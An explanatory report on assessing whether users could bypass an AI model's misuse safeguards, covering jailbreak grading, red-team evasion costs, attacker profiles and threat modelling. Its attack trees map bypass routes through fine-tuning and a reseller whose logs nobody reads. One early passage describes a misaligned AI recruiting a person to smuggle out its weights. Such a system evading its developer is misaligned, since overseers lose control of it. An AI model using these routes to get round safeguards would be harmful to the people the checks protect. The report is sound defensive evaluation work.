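# Assessing whether people could get around the safeguards of an AI model

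## What does it mean to get around a model's safeguards?

Companies that build large AI models usually offer them to the public with safeguards. They train the model to decline harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, check who holds an account, and monitor how people use the service. In *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, defines misuse safeguards as the technical measures developers use to keep users from getting harmful information or actions from an AI system.

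A *bypass* is success, by any route, in getting help that the developer meant the safeguards to prevent. A *jailbreak* is a bypass that works through what the user writes to the model. Many people use the words interchangeably, as Anthropic does in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but the distinction is useful in testing. Someone might get past an account check and then ask a plain question, and a test that tries only unusual wording will never find that route. Before a model reaches the public, assessors have to work out who might manage a bypass, by which route, and how much time, effort and money it would take.

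The people trying to get around the safeguards are users with bad intentions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), separates misuse, where the user is the adversary, from misalignment, where the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. The two can mix, as in the paper's example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. But defences against one do not carry over to the other, so misalignment needs separate tests. The AI Security Institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* points out that misuse safeguards are not designed to withstand deliberate subversion by an AI.

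### Models and deployments

A *deployment* is a way of offering a model to users, with its own interfaces, user checks and safeguards. One model may have several. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Whether such a model is safe depends on the deployment. One deployment might block a request that the other answers in full, and both outcomes might be correct.

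The rest of this discussion uses the example of a hypothetical developer whose new model can help with serious cyber attacks. The developer plans to offer the model through four channels: a chat app, an API (which lets other companies' software send requests to the model), a fine-tuning service (which lets customers train the model further on their own examples) and a cloud partner that resells access.

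| Channel | Whom the developer can identify | What sets the channel apart |
|---|---|---|
| Chat app | The account holder | The developer runs every filter and keeps every log |
| API | The business that pays | That business's own users may write the requests |
| Fine-tuning service | The business that pays | The customer's examples change the model's behaviour |
| Cloud partner | The partner's customer, if the partner shares its records | Another company opens the accounts and may hold the logs |

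This arrangement is invented, but ones like it are common. Anthropic's channels for Fable 5 include its own chat site, coding tool and developer platform, as well as the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Fine-tuning deserves particular suspicion. The AI Security Institute lists it, along with insiders, among the other forms of access that need defending. In its early lessons from testing, the institute also gives opening a fine-tuning API as an example of a change that can require a new round of tests.

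### One request, from login to review

Suppose a user of the chat app asks for help with an attack. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible set of safeguards for an AI assistant, and the hypothetical developer can adopt these safeguards.

The user first needs an account. The developer has checked the account holder's identity, a practice banks call "know your customer", so a banned person will struggle to open another account and may look suspicious trying. The user's request then goes through an input filter, which is a *classifier*, a smaller AI system trained to tell harmful text from harmless text. If the classifier flags the request, the system rejects it and logs the incident. Otherwise the request reaches the model, which has been trained to decline anything that would aid large-scale harm.

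If the model does answer, a second classifier reads the request and the answer together before the user sees anything, because a bland question can lead to a dangerous answer. Like the first filter, it blocks and logs suspicious exchanges. The slower controls use this log. Repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban. If the record is bad enough, a human reviewer examines it and reports the user to the authorities.

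When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also requires 30-day retention of Fable customers' data. It concedes that this rule causes real problems with customers, but defends it as the way to study and fix jailbreaks. How long a developer keeps logs therefore affects its safeguards as well as its customers' privacy.

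Filters act before the user gets an answer, while review happens afterwards, sometimes when the user already has what they wanted. Review is useful because it can cut short a longer attempt. Developers call layering these controls defence in depth, but the combined protection is not simply the sum of what each layer provides. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to test controls both individually and together, because controls that work correctly alone can create weaknesses when combined.

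### System, access and maintenance safeguards

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts all these measures into three kinds.

*System safeguards* stop people who already have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system. A real-time monitor such as the output filter is one example.

*Access safeguards* keep threat actors, the people or groups who might attempt misuse, from reaching the system. One example is vetting organisations before giving them a less guarded version.

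*Maintenance safeguards* keep the other measures working over time, for example by quickly fixing newly found weaknesses. In Clymer and colleagues' design, the developer pays outsiders to report jailbreaks and updates both the model and its classifiers every 24 hours.

Filters alone are not enough in cybersecurity, because the same work, such as breaking into a system or writing code that exploits a flaw, can be a crime or a legitimate job. In its account of Fable 5's classifiers, Anthropic says the difference depends on who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A filter that checks only the text of a request is unlikely to establish either, but a vetting process might. Until it has better ways to limit access to known good actors, Anthropic expects to block this kind of work on Fable 5 for everyone, including legitimate professionals.

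Nearly all of this assumes that the developer, or a partner it trusts, runs the model on its own machines. The AI Security Institute considers access safeguards, maintenance safeguards and monitors around the model largely infeasible once the weights are public. Users can also then train the model to stop refusing. Stolen weights would cause much the same problems, but the Institute's principles don't cover preventing theft, which it treats as a matter for security safeguards.

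### Capability, safeguard strength and remaining risk

Public arguments about bypasses tend to conflate three questions: what the model can do without safeguards, how well the safeguards resist attempts to bypass them, and how much risk remains once they are in place. The answer to one can be worrying even if the answer to another is reassuring, and the evidence for each is different.

Developers first test whether the model could help with an attack, using what Clymer and colleagues call the pre-mitigation assistant, a version trained to answer every request. If that version cannot help, the developer does not need to show that the safeguards work. If it can, the developer has to show that the system is safe despite the model's capabilities. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, four large developers (Anthropic, OpenAI,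 Google DeepMind and xAI) have moved to this harder argument for biology, after earlier claiming that their models lacked dangerous capabilities.

To learn how well safeguards hold, a developer engages a *red team*, people who try to defeat the safeguards safely and report what they find. The most useful result is an *evasion cost*, which is the time, money and skill needed to get around the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues plot this as a curve for each red-team member, showing hours spent evading the safeguards against the number of harmful requests fulfilled.

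Remaining risk depends on both, and on the world outside. The relevant quantity is *uplift*, the increase in a threat actor's chance of causing harm compared with having no access to the model. Some invented figures show how the pieces fit. Say the unguarded model would save a novice attacker 100 hours. If getting the same help through the safeguards takes five hours, the attacker keeps nearly all of the gain. If it takes 300, the attacker would do better to leave the model alone. Now put the five-hour safeguards on a model that saves nobody any time over a search engine. The safeguards are just as poor, but little depends on them. (The sum is too kind in one respect. Attackers share what they find, so one person's 300 hours may be another person's five minutes.)

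The baseline also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a real software flaw from December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw at that time, so a jailbreak that led a model to discover it would have been severe. The same finding today rates zero because every scanner already detects the flaw.

Inferring risk from how hard the safeguards are to evade is the least certain part of the assessment. Shah and colleagues write that red teaming can quantify how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this figure to overall risk needs more research. Clymer and colleagues offer a quantitative model for relating the two, but it uses surveyed expert judgements, so its output can be no more reliable than those judgements.

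### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks vary widely in what they unblock, and Anthropic grades them accordingly. Because classifiers make mistakes, the company sets its own to block many requests that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls the *safety margin*. A *minor* jailbreak gets past the classifier but only for requests within this buffer, so the answer is very unlikely to do harm. A *narrow* harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific harmful behaviour, while a *universal* jailbreak unblocks an entire class of them.

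Breadth matters because serious harm usually takes several steps. An attacker with a narrow jailbreak gets help with one step and has to find another jailbreak for the next, while a universal jailbreak may cover them all. Clymer and colleagues define "universal" more strictly than Anthropic does. The technique must be automatic, or trivial for a person to carry out, and the answers must match what unrestricted access would give. A technique that opens a whole class of requests but yields muddled answers could meet Anthropic's definition but not theirs, so two reports of a "universal jailbreak" may describe quite different findings. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes one proposal for a common scale, from the Frontier Model Forum, which rates a jailbreak by the capability it adds, its scope and how easily people can deploy it.

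Some way around a model's safeguards can almost always be found. *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance*, in CIR Magazine, reports that the AI Security Institute found a bypass for every system it had tested, although universal jailbreaks that once took its red team minutes to find had come to take longer. A screenshot of a single success is therefore weak evidence. The answer may fall within the safety margin, repeat what any free tool would provide, or be wrong. Clymer and colleagues have graders score each answer from 0 (no help at all) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model), which identifies the useless ones.

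A single refusal is no better, because it doesn't show what would happen on the next attempt, through another channel or later in a conversation. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic itself argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how models behave in real use. A system that refused everything would also refuse every harmful request, but it would be useless. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore measures both whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they answer harmless ones.

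The cost of a jailbreak is more informative than either anecdote. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI examined how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four models *reliably* into assisting with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, but Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could not be under the same conditions. These results apply only to those tests in July 2026, and a better-funded or more patient attacker could get a different result.

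### The five steps of a safeguard evaluation

In February 2025, the AI Security Institute published a five-step procedure for turning such evidence into a decision. The hypothetical developer can follow the steps in order.

1. **State the requirements.** A usage policy might forbid customers to carry out malicious cyber attacks with the model. The AI Security Institute recommends turning that rule for users into a demand on the safeguards: they must prevent users from doing so. The statement should also name the threat actors and the assumptions behind it, because safeguards that stop a bored teenager may not stop a criminal group.

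2. **Plan the safeguards.** The developer lists the system, access and maintenance safeguards it intends to use. With four channels it needs to do this four times, since an identity check in the chat app does nothing about a customer whom the cloud partner signed up. Commercially sensitive details need not go to everyone involved.

3. **Gather evidence.** Red teams attack the safeguards together or one at a time. Developers can also run fixed sets of test requests, or have AI tools search for weaknesses. The Institute wants third parties either to collect some of this evidence or to assess what the developer has collected.

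4. **Plan the reassessment.** Safeguards that hold on release day can fail later as new jailbreaks appear, so the developer commits in advance to testing again at regular intervals.

5. **Decide.** The developer combines the evidence and the reassessment plan into a written justification that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them. The Institute encourages developers to show this to outside reviewers and to publish a version, with redactions where necessary.

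Writing the requirements before running the tests guards against a developer's temptation to fit the requirements to the results.

The steps do not specify how much risk is acceptable. Clymer and colleagues, who build on the same procedure, address this with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that risk stays below a stated level in a stated setting. In their account, the developer sets a threshold for expected harm and does not deploy any assistant whose estimated risk exceeds it. It also keeps testing after release so that it can repair the safeguards or restrict access before the estimate passes the threshold. If the hypothetical developer applies the procedure to each channel separately, it may well reach different decisions. It could release the chat app on schedule and hold back the fine-tuning service until the evidence for that deployment is as good.

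## Who might try, and what must the safeguards prevent?

The hypothetical developer cannot tell whether its safeguards are good enough until it has decided whom they should stop. An employee with access to an unfiltered copy of the model, for instance, never meets the filters at all. Five things about a threat actor make the difference:

- *Aim*: what the person wants. Someone who wants a screenshot to post online stops at the first success, while an extortionist needs help that holds up through a whole attack.
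- *Domain skill*: what they already know about the harmful activity, here breaking into computers.
- *Skill with AI systems*: how good they are at getting what they want from a model, including past its safeguards.
- *Resources*: money and time.
- *Starting access*: what they can reach on the first day, such as an ordinary account, a business contract for fine-tuning or a staff login.

Subject expertise and skill at getting past safeguards need separate entries because a person may have only one of them. A professional security tester can immediately tell whether an answer is correct but may never have tried to get past a filter, while a hobbyist who collects jailbreaks may get the answer without knowing whether it would work.

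### From the lone novice to the state

Clymer and colleagues build their example around a single actor, the *novice* or "lone wolf", an individual with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. RAND, an American research organisation, covers a much wider range in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which grades attackers by "operational capacity" from OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the definitions:

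| Category | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur | One, with some limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No access or infrastructure |
| OC2, professional opportunist | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure; only insiders have access |
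| OC4, leading cyber institution | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | State resources, such as intercepted communications |
| OC5, top-priority state operation | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Access built up over decades |

RAND designed this scale for people trying to steal a model, so it has no entry for skill with AI systems. It also ranks everyone in a single order, with each category able to do whatever those below it can, which RAND acknowledges is a simplification. Clymer and colleagues' novice doesn't fit this ranking, having less skill than OC1 but more money than OC2. Insiders also fit badly, because they have far less money and expertise than a syndicate but much better access. RAND groups insiders with syndicates only because defending against either takes a similar investment, though the defensive measures overlap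 only in part.

The hypothetical developer writes four attacker profiles. The *novice* has a grudge against a former employer, no security experience, an ordinary account on the chat app, and the $30,000 budget from Clymer and colleagues. The *criminal group* resembles OC3's outsiders. It consists of ten professionals who want money, can check the model's answers, and can open or steal many accounts. The *insider* works for the developer or its cloud partner and has little money, but knows how the safeguards work and who can switch them off. The *state* wants intelligence or the ability to cause disruption. It has staff and patience, and could steal the model.

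### Which actors have misused models?

Developers' threat reports on misuse they have found and stopped help show which attacker profiles are realistic. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a large-scale extortion operation, a fraudulent employment scheme from North Korea, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a wider range of actors. A Russian-speaking operator whom Anthropic links to state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage operation were undergraduates. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. Over one month, a French-speaking hacktivist working alone and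 entirely on stolen API keys pursued 42 targets, including political parties and media outlets, and broke into at least 14.

Anthropic says campaigns like the hacktivist's would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. It concludes that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. A profile should therefore record what the actor can do *without* the model, since an assessor who judges skill from the finished attack will mistake the model's work for the actor's own.

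Anthropic's data on banned accounts support the same conclusion, though less firmly. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The share of actors at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

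Better detection may explain part of that rise, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. The sample might partly explain the weak correlation, since skilled people who hide their work well are less likely to be banned. The score measures how worrying a case looks to Anthropic and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

These reports cover selected cases, so they can't be used to estimate how common misuse is. Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it has found, and Guru and colleagues picked accounts with enough detail to classify. Neither source includes people who succeeded unnoticed. Each developer also sees only part of an operation, because threat actors may use different AI models at different stages, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). Only one of Anthropic's 2026 cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models, and it was a case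 of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), so these cases are poor evidence about Anthropic's strongest safeguards.

Anthropic's 2026 report doesn't include insiders in its summary of actors, which is unsurprising because the team looks for misuse in customers' accounts. The report probably undercounts states for a different reason. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A threat report can show that a type of actor exists, but a type missing from it may simply have avoided detection.

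### Writing the safeguard requirement

The hypothetical developer's usage policy says that users may not carry out cyber attacks. The first of the five steps turns this rule into a demand on the safeguards, but no test could settle whether they meet it. "Users" takes in everyone from a schoolchild to an intelligence agency, and "cyber attacks" everything from guessing a password to shutting down a power grid. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises developers to spell out the tools, skills and resources an attack needs, the capability of the actors and the intentions they have in mind. For the chat app, the developer writes:

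1. **Behaviour.** The safeguards must prevent the model from giving working help with breaking into a company's network and taking control of it. Explaining published flaws in general terms does not count.
2. **Actor.** The person has no professional experience in computer security but can follow advice about jailbreaks that others have posted online.
3. **Resources.** They have up to $30,000 and 300 hours, spread over three months.
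4. **Assumptions.** They start with an ordinary, verified account and no inside help. Nobody is selling a working universal jailbreak for less than $30,000. They can already use the free tools and openly downloadable models available on 1 October 2026.
5. **Pass criterion.** Red-team members at least as capable as this person, with the same money and time, each attempt 20 tasks that represent steps in such an attack. The safeguards pass if no member gets useful answers to more than two tasks within 300 hours.

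The numbers are invented, except for the $30,000, and a real developer would have to defend each one. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective or to compare them across models. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies report results on shared benchmarks, including how often their safeguards block harmless requests. The hypothetical developer could add a limit on such errors to its pass criterion.

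The same criterion can be stricter or laxer depending on who the testers are and which tasks they attempt. Clymer and colleagues want red-team members who are more competent on average than the novices they stand in for, know at least as much about the safeguards, and earn large sums for getting past them. If those people fail, a novice probably will too. When there are too many ways of causing harm to test them all, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or especially close to legitimate work. A user who can't get help with those tasks is unlikely to get help with the rest.

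Clymer and colleagues count something as an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it, because they assume a novice cannot cause large-scale harm any faster. That assumption transfers less well to cybersecurity. Anthropic describes a break-in in which suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters went from one stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Those were experienced criminals, and the three hours exclude their preparation, but the case is still a reason to set no minimum time in a cyber requirement. Clymer and colleagues also say that their kind of safety case is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open question.

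### The same test result for different actors

Suppose the fastest red-team member needs 400 hours to get useful answers on a third task. The chat app passes, because the novice has only 300 hours.

If the attacker is a criminal group instead of a novice, the same result is a failure. Ten people working 40 hours a week can put in 400 hours in one week if they can divide the work, and RAND's syndicate has months. How much harm would follow is uncertain, since professionals already know much of what the model could tell them. The Frontier Model Forum similarly notes that highly skilled, well-resourced actors may get less immediate value from AI tools but may be the most capable of causing great harm. It also finds that developers' safety frameworks focus on low-skilled actors and generally set no thresholds for highly skilled ones.

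The 400 hours are irrelevant to an insider who can reach an unfiltered version of the model, so the developer would have to test staff permissions and internal logs instead.

A state could spend many times 400 hours on an attack. Cost estimates are also misleading for states because, as RAND points out, they develop methods of attack once and reuse them, and each reuse costs much less than the first use. The developer may reasonably leave states out of this requirement and deal with them through the security measures that protect the model from theft, but it should say so. Otherwise readers may assume that safeguards that passed a test against novices would stop everyone.

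These verdicts also depend on one another. If the criminal group finds a universal jailbreak and sells it for $5,000, the novice can buy it in an afternoon instead of spending 400 hours finding one, and the chat app no longer meets its requirement. This is why the assumptions include the price of jailbreaks. In Clymer and colleagues' design, the developer itself buys jailbreaks on black markets once a novice could afford them.

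### What could the actor get elsewhere?

The developer's last assumption, about which tools the novice already has, sets the *baseline* for measuring uplift, because the model adds little if a free tool gives the same help. Amazon includes this comparison in its threshold for dangerous cyber capability. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a model meets that threshold if it gives a moderately skilled actor material uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools".

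The estimate of how much a model helps an attacker depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose an attack would take a novice 500 hours with a search engine, 350 with an openly downloadable model, 220 with a competitor's jailbroken model, and 200 with the developer's own model without its safeguards. The developer's model then saves 300, 150 or 20 hours, depending on the comparison. The developer has an obvious reason to prefer the last figure, since it makes the model look least dangerous.

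The main objection to measuring against existing tools is that every developer can point to the competitor with the weakest safeguards. After FAR.AI cheaply jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a company with a similar model could have argued that anyone with a few hundred dollars could already get the same help. Two developers could even drop their safeguards on the ground that the other's model was just as easy to misuse, and both comparisons would be correct.

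The baseline should still account for competitors' models, because people move between models and uplift depends on what they can actually do. The developer should have to state its baseline, naming each tool and version, the date, the cost and the skill required, and include a test showing that the actor in the profile could get the help that way. It should also have to recheck the baseline, because a competitor may fix a flaw within days, which would invalidate any argument that relied on it. Openly downloadable models make a more stable baseline because nobody can recall the copies.

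Rechecking the baseline can miss gradual change. If a developer always compares its new model with the latest alternatives, each release may add only a little help while the total grows large. Keeping an old baseline alongside the current one would reveal this. Disclosure does not fully answer the objection either, since two developers could openly cite each other's models as existing help. An assessor can prevent this by requiring the safeguards to pass without counting competitors' guarded models. The hypothetical developer has taken this stricter approach, so its baseline lists only free tools and openly downloadable models.

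## How are the possible attack routes mapped?

Once the hypothetical developer has written its requirement, it knows whom it has to stop and for how long, but not how that person could get around the safeguards. An *attack route* is a sequence of steps by which a threat actor could reach the harmful capability despite the safeguards. A model sold through four channels will have more routes than anyone can list from memory. Security engineers have had the same problem with ordinary software since the 1990s, and they call finding and recording such routes *threat modelling*. Most of their methods carry over to language models, though some carry over badly.

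Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, organises the work around four questions:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

Shostack kept the wording plain so that anyone from an intern to the chief executive could answer. The third question allows more answers than "How do we fix it?" would. The developer can remove a risk, for instance by not offering fine-tuning. It can also reduce the risk, pass it to someone else, or accept it and write down why.

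Who counts as "we" is harder to settle. Shostack wants each team to examine the part it is working on, because that is the part it can change, and he warns that the wider the view of a system, the less of the analysis is usable. But this advice can leave some bypasses unexamined. The chat team and the fine-tuning team could both do excellent work while the attacker goes through the cloud partner, which neither team works on. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues observe in *Threat Modeling* that threats often appear only when people join systems together. Somebody at the developer therefore has to be responsible for a map of all four channels, even if each team fills in its own part.

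### Drawing the system

People often answer the first question with a *data-flow diagram*, which shows where information enters a system, where it goes and where it is stored. Hernan and colleagues describe how Microsoft drew these diagrams with four kinds of element and then added lines called trust boundaries.

| Element | Meaning | In the developer's system |
|---|---|---|
| Outside party | A person or system beyond the developer's control | Chat users; API customers; those customers' own users; fine-tuning customers; the cloud partner; the partner's customers |
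| Process | A running program | Identity check; input filter; model; output filter; fine-tuning job |
| Data store | Information at rest | Account records; safety logs; customers' training examples; model weights |
| Data flow | Information in motion | Requests; answers; uploaded examples; log entries |
| Trust boundary | A line between what the developer trusts and what it doesn't | Between the public and the chat app; between the developer and its partner |

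Trust boundaries deserve the most attention. According to Tufts University's *Overview of Threat Modeling*, calls that cross one often need authentication and authorisation, and the receiver may have to treat the data as untrusted. Hernan and colleagues admit that these boundaries are perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram.

They also give rules for spotting a bad diagram. One is that a data store that programs write to and nobody reads is a sign that something is missing. In the chat app, the developer reads the safety log and acts on it. When the developer draws the cloud partner's channel, entries go into the partner's log, but no arrow leads out. Nobody reads that log for misuse, so nobody bans the users responsible. The developer finds this gap by drawing the diagram, before considering any attackers.

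Another rule is to draw everyone on the far side of a boundary as a plain outside party, because attackers don't have to use the software the designer had in mind. Even if an API customer promises that its app filters requests, the developer should draw that customer as one blank box and not rely on filters the developer can't check.

Fine-tuning complicates the mapping, because the examples a customer uploads change the model on the developer's side of the boundary. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) told Microsoft's reviewers to assume that an attacker had already compromised both the training data and whoever provided it. They also had reviewers ask whether a partner could put its own front end on the service, and whether Microsoft could promptly revoke that partner's access. Both questions apply to the hypothetical developer's reseller.

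### STRIDE at the partner's boundary

To answer the second question, what can go wrong, Microsoft's engineers used a checklist called STRIDE, named after the initials of six kinds of threat. Each is the failure of a property a secure system should have. Shostack, who taught the method there, found that brainstorming worked much better with some structure of this kind. The six categories might yield the following threats at the boundary between the cloud partner and the developer.

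| Threat | Property it breaks | Example at the partner's boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A customer whom the developer banned returns under another name |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone changes the label that identifies which customer sent a request |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A customer denies sending harmful requests and the logs can't settle it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Details of how the filters work leak to customers |
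| Denial of service | Availability | Reviewers receive so many alerts that they never reach the serious ones |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An ordinary customer reaches a version meant for vetted security firms |

In Hernan and colleagues' scheme, spoofing and repudiation apply to outside parties; tampering, disclosure and denial of service apply to data flows and data stores; and all six categories apply to processes. The developer's diagram has six outside parties, five processes, four stores and four flows. Asking one question per applicable category for each element gives 12 + 30 + 12 + 12 = 66 questions. Many of these questions have dull answers, but a person working from memory would skip some of the others.

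The categories also need some reinterpretation for this purpose. An ordinary denial-of-service attack crashes a website, which annoys customers but doesn't help an intruder get anything from the model. If an attack crashes the output filter, however, the developer has to know whether answers then stop or go out unchecked. Hernan and colleagues list the relevant design principle, that a system should "fail closed", which here means that answers stop.

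### Where a language model fits badly

A jailbreak is hard to place in the table. The user logs in under their own name, sends text they are entitled to send, and tampers with nothing. Elevation of privilege is the closest category, and Marshall and colleagues chose it as the traditional parallel for inputs that steer a model to an attacker's chosen result. But an engineer can look up the privilege settings in ordinary software, while no comparable list exists of the answers a model is allowed to give.

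Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* attributes the difficulty to how models take input. Traditional software treats what an untrusted user types as data. A language model receives the developer's instructions and the user's words together, and it may act on either. The developer therefore can't draw a dependable trust boundary between instructions and data inside the model. Microsoft recommends drawing one a step earlier, around the stage that combines instructions, conversation history and outside documents into the text the model receives. If the hypothetical developer adds that stage as a sixth process, it has six more questions to answer.

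The other difficulty is that the same input can produce different outputs on different runs, so a single refusal proves little. Suppose a request has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer each time, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 18% after 20 attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from failure and a model may refuse one wording every time. Still, limiting the number of attempts can matter as much as lowering the odds of each one, which makes the missing bans at the cloud partner look worse.

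Microsoft would also rank threats by severity alone, rather than multiplying severity by likelihood as risk managers traditionally do, because behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global service. It would use frequency to choose the form of the response, with human review for rare failures and automatic controls for common ones. This approach is sound for harms that can happen to any user by accident, but for a deliberate attacker, the number of interactions worldwide matters less than the number of attempts that one person can make.

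Assessors should also examine the system around the model. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, fault traditional security assessments for overlooking risks specific to AI, but also stress that the model is one component of a larger system. They add that for an attacker who can get into the surrounding software, attacking the AI that way is often more practical than using the mathematical attacks common in the research literature. Checking who can edit the account records may therefore be more useful than spending another week on unusual prompts.

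### Abuse cases

STRIDE produces a long list of separate faults, but an attacker needs a path through several of them. An *abuse case*, often called a misuse case, describes one such path as a short story about one person.

Mead (2018), in *Adventures in Threat Modeling*, presents a version called Persona non Grata, in which the analysts invent an unwelcome user and write down that person's motives, goals and skills before working out what they would do. One example is "Mike", a bitter former contractor who releases sewage into local parks and rivers and makes it look like a malfunction. Mead based him on Vitek Boden, whom an Australian court convicted of causing a sewage release in Queensland in 2000. The hypothetical developer already has a similar figure in its novice with a grudge, and can write:

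- **Actor.** A former employee with no security experience, whose chat account the developer has banned.
- **Goal.** Working help with breaking into the old employer's network.
- **Path.** The person opens an account with the cloud partner, gets past the refusals and filters, and carries on after the system flags the requests, because nobody acts on the partner's log.
- **Capture points.** The partner could check new customers against the developer's list of banned people. It could also send flagged requests to the developer, which would need a way to suspend one customer of the partner without cutting off the rest.

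The last heading comes from a template that *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* used to document threats. A capture point describes how someone might prevent or detect the misuse, so the story leads directly to possible safeguards.

Abuse cases are easy to read, and a lawyer or product manager can judge whether one seems realistic. Their weakness is that each follows a single path. If the partner starts banning people, the former employee in the story fails, but a real attacker would try something else.

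### Attack trees

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) gives a method for comparing the alternatives. The analyst writes the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of achieving it beneath, then breaks each of those down in the same way. At an OR node, any one branch is enough. For example, someone can open a safe by picking the lock, learning the combination or cutting through the metal. An AND node requires every branch. To overhear the combination, a thief has to both listen to the owner's conversation and get the owner to say the numbers.

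Once the lowest entries have costs, the rest is arithmetic, working upwards:

- cost of an OR node = the smallest of its branches' costs
- cost of an AND node = the sum of its branches' costs

Schneier priced the attacks on the safe in dollars. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a book section on the same technique, suggests that time may be more useful when attackers have the skill to do the work themselves rather than hire others. The hypothetical developer uses hours because its requirement for the chat app gives the novice 300 hours. It draws the following tree before any tests, so every number is a guess. The four routes are alternatives (OR), and a person taking one has to complete all of its steps (AND).

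| Route | Steps and hours | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Obtain the account, 2; defeat refusals and filters, 60; survive bans, 18 | 80 |
| Fine-tuning service | Pass the checks on customers and their examples, 30; train the model and get answers, 20 | 50 |
| Cloud partner | Obtain an account, 5; defeat refusals and filters, 60 | 65 |
| Stolen weights | Out of this actor's reach | – |

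The novice can't steal the weights, though a state could. The developer still keeps the weight-theft branch in the table. In the book chapter *Attack Trees*, Shostack (2014) advises marking closed branches instead of deleting them, so that later readers can see that somebody considered them.

Reaching the goal takes 50 hours, the time needed for the fine-tuning route. The obvious response is to tighten the checks on fine-tuning customers. Suppose the developer does this, and the checks now take 110 hours to pass instead of 30. The developer might also persuade the cloud partner to ban people, which adds 18 hours, as it does in the chat app.

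| Controls added | Ordinary account | Fine-tuning | Cloud partner | Cheapest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 50 | 65 | 50 |
| Tighter fine-tuning checks | 80 | 130 | 65 | 65 |
| Bans at the partner | 80 | 50 | 83 | 50 |
| Both | 80 | 130 | 83 | 80 |

The tighter checks add 80 hours to the fine-tuning route but only 15 to the attacker's task, because the attacker switches to the cloud partner. A control on one route adds no further delay once another route is faster. Checks that raised the fine-tuning route to 65 hours would have been just as effective on their own, and even with the partner's bans in place, raising it above 80 hours would not delay this attacker any further.

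The table also shows that a control's value depends on which other controls are in place. Bans at the partner achieve nothing by themselves, because the attacker would use fine-tuning anyway. Once the developer tightens the fine-tuning checks, the same bans add 15 hours to the attack. A manager who evaluated the two proposals separately would reject the bans as useless.

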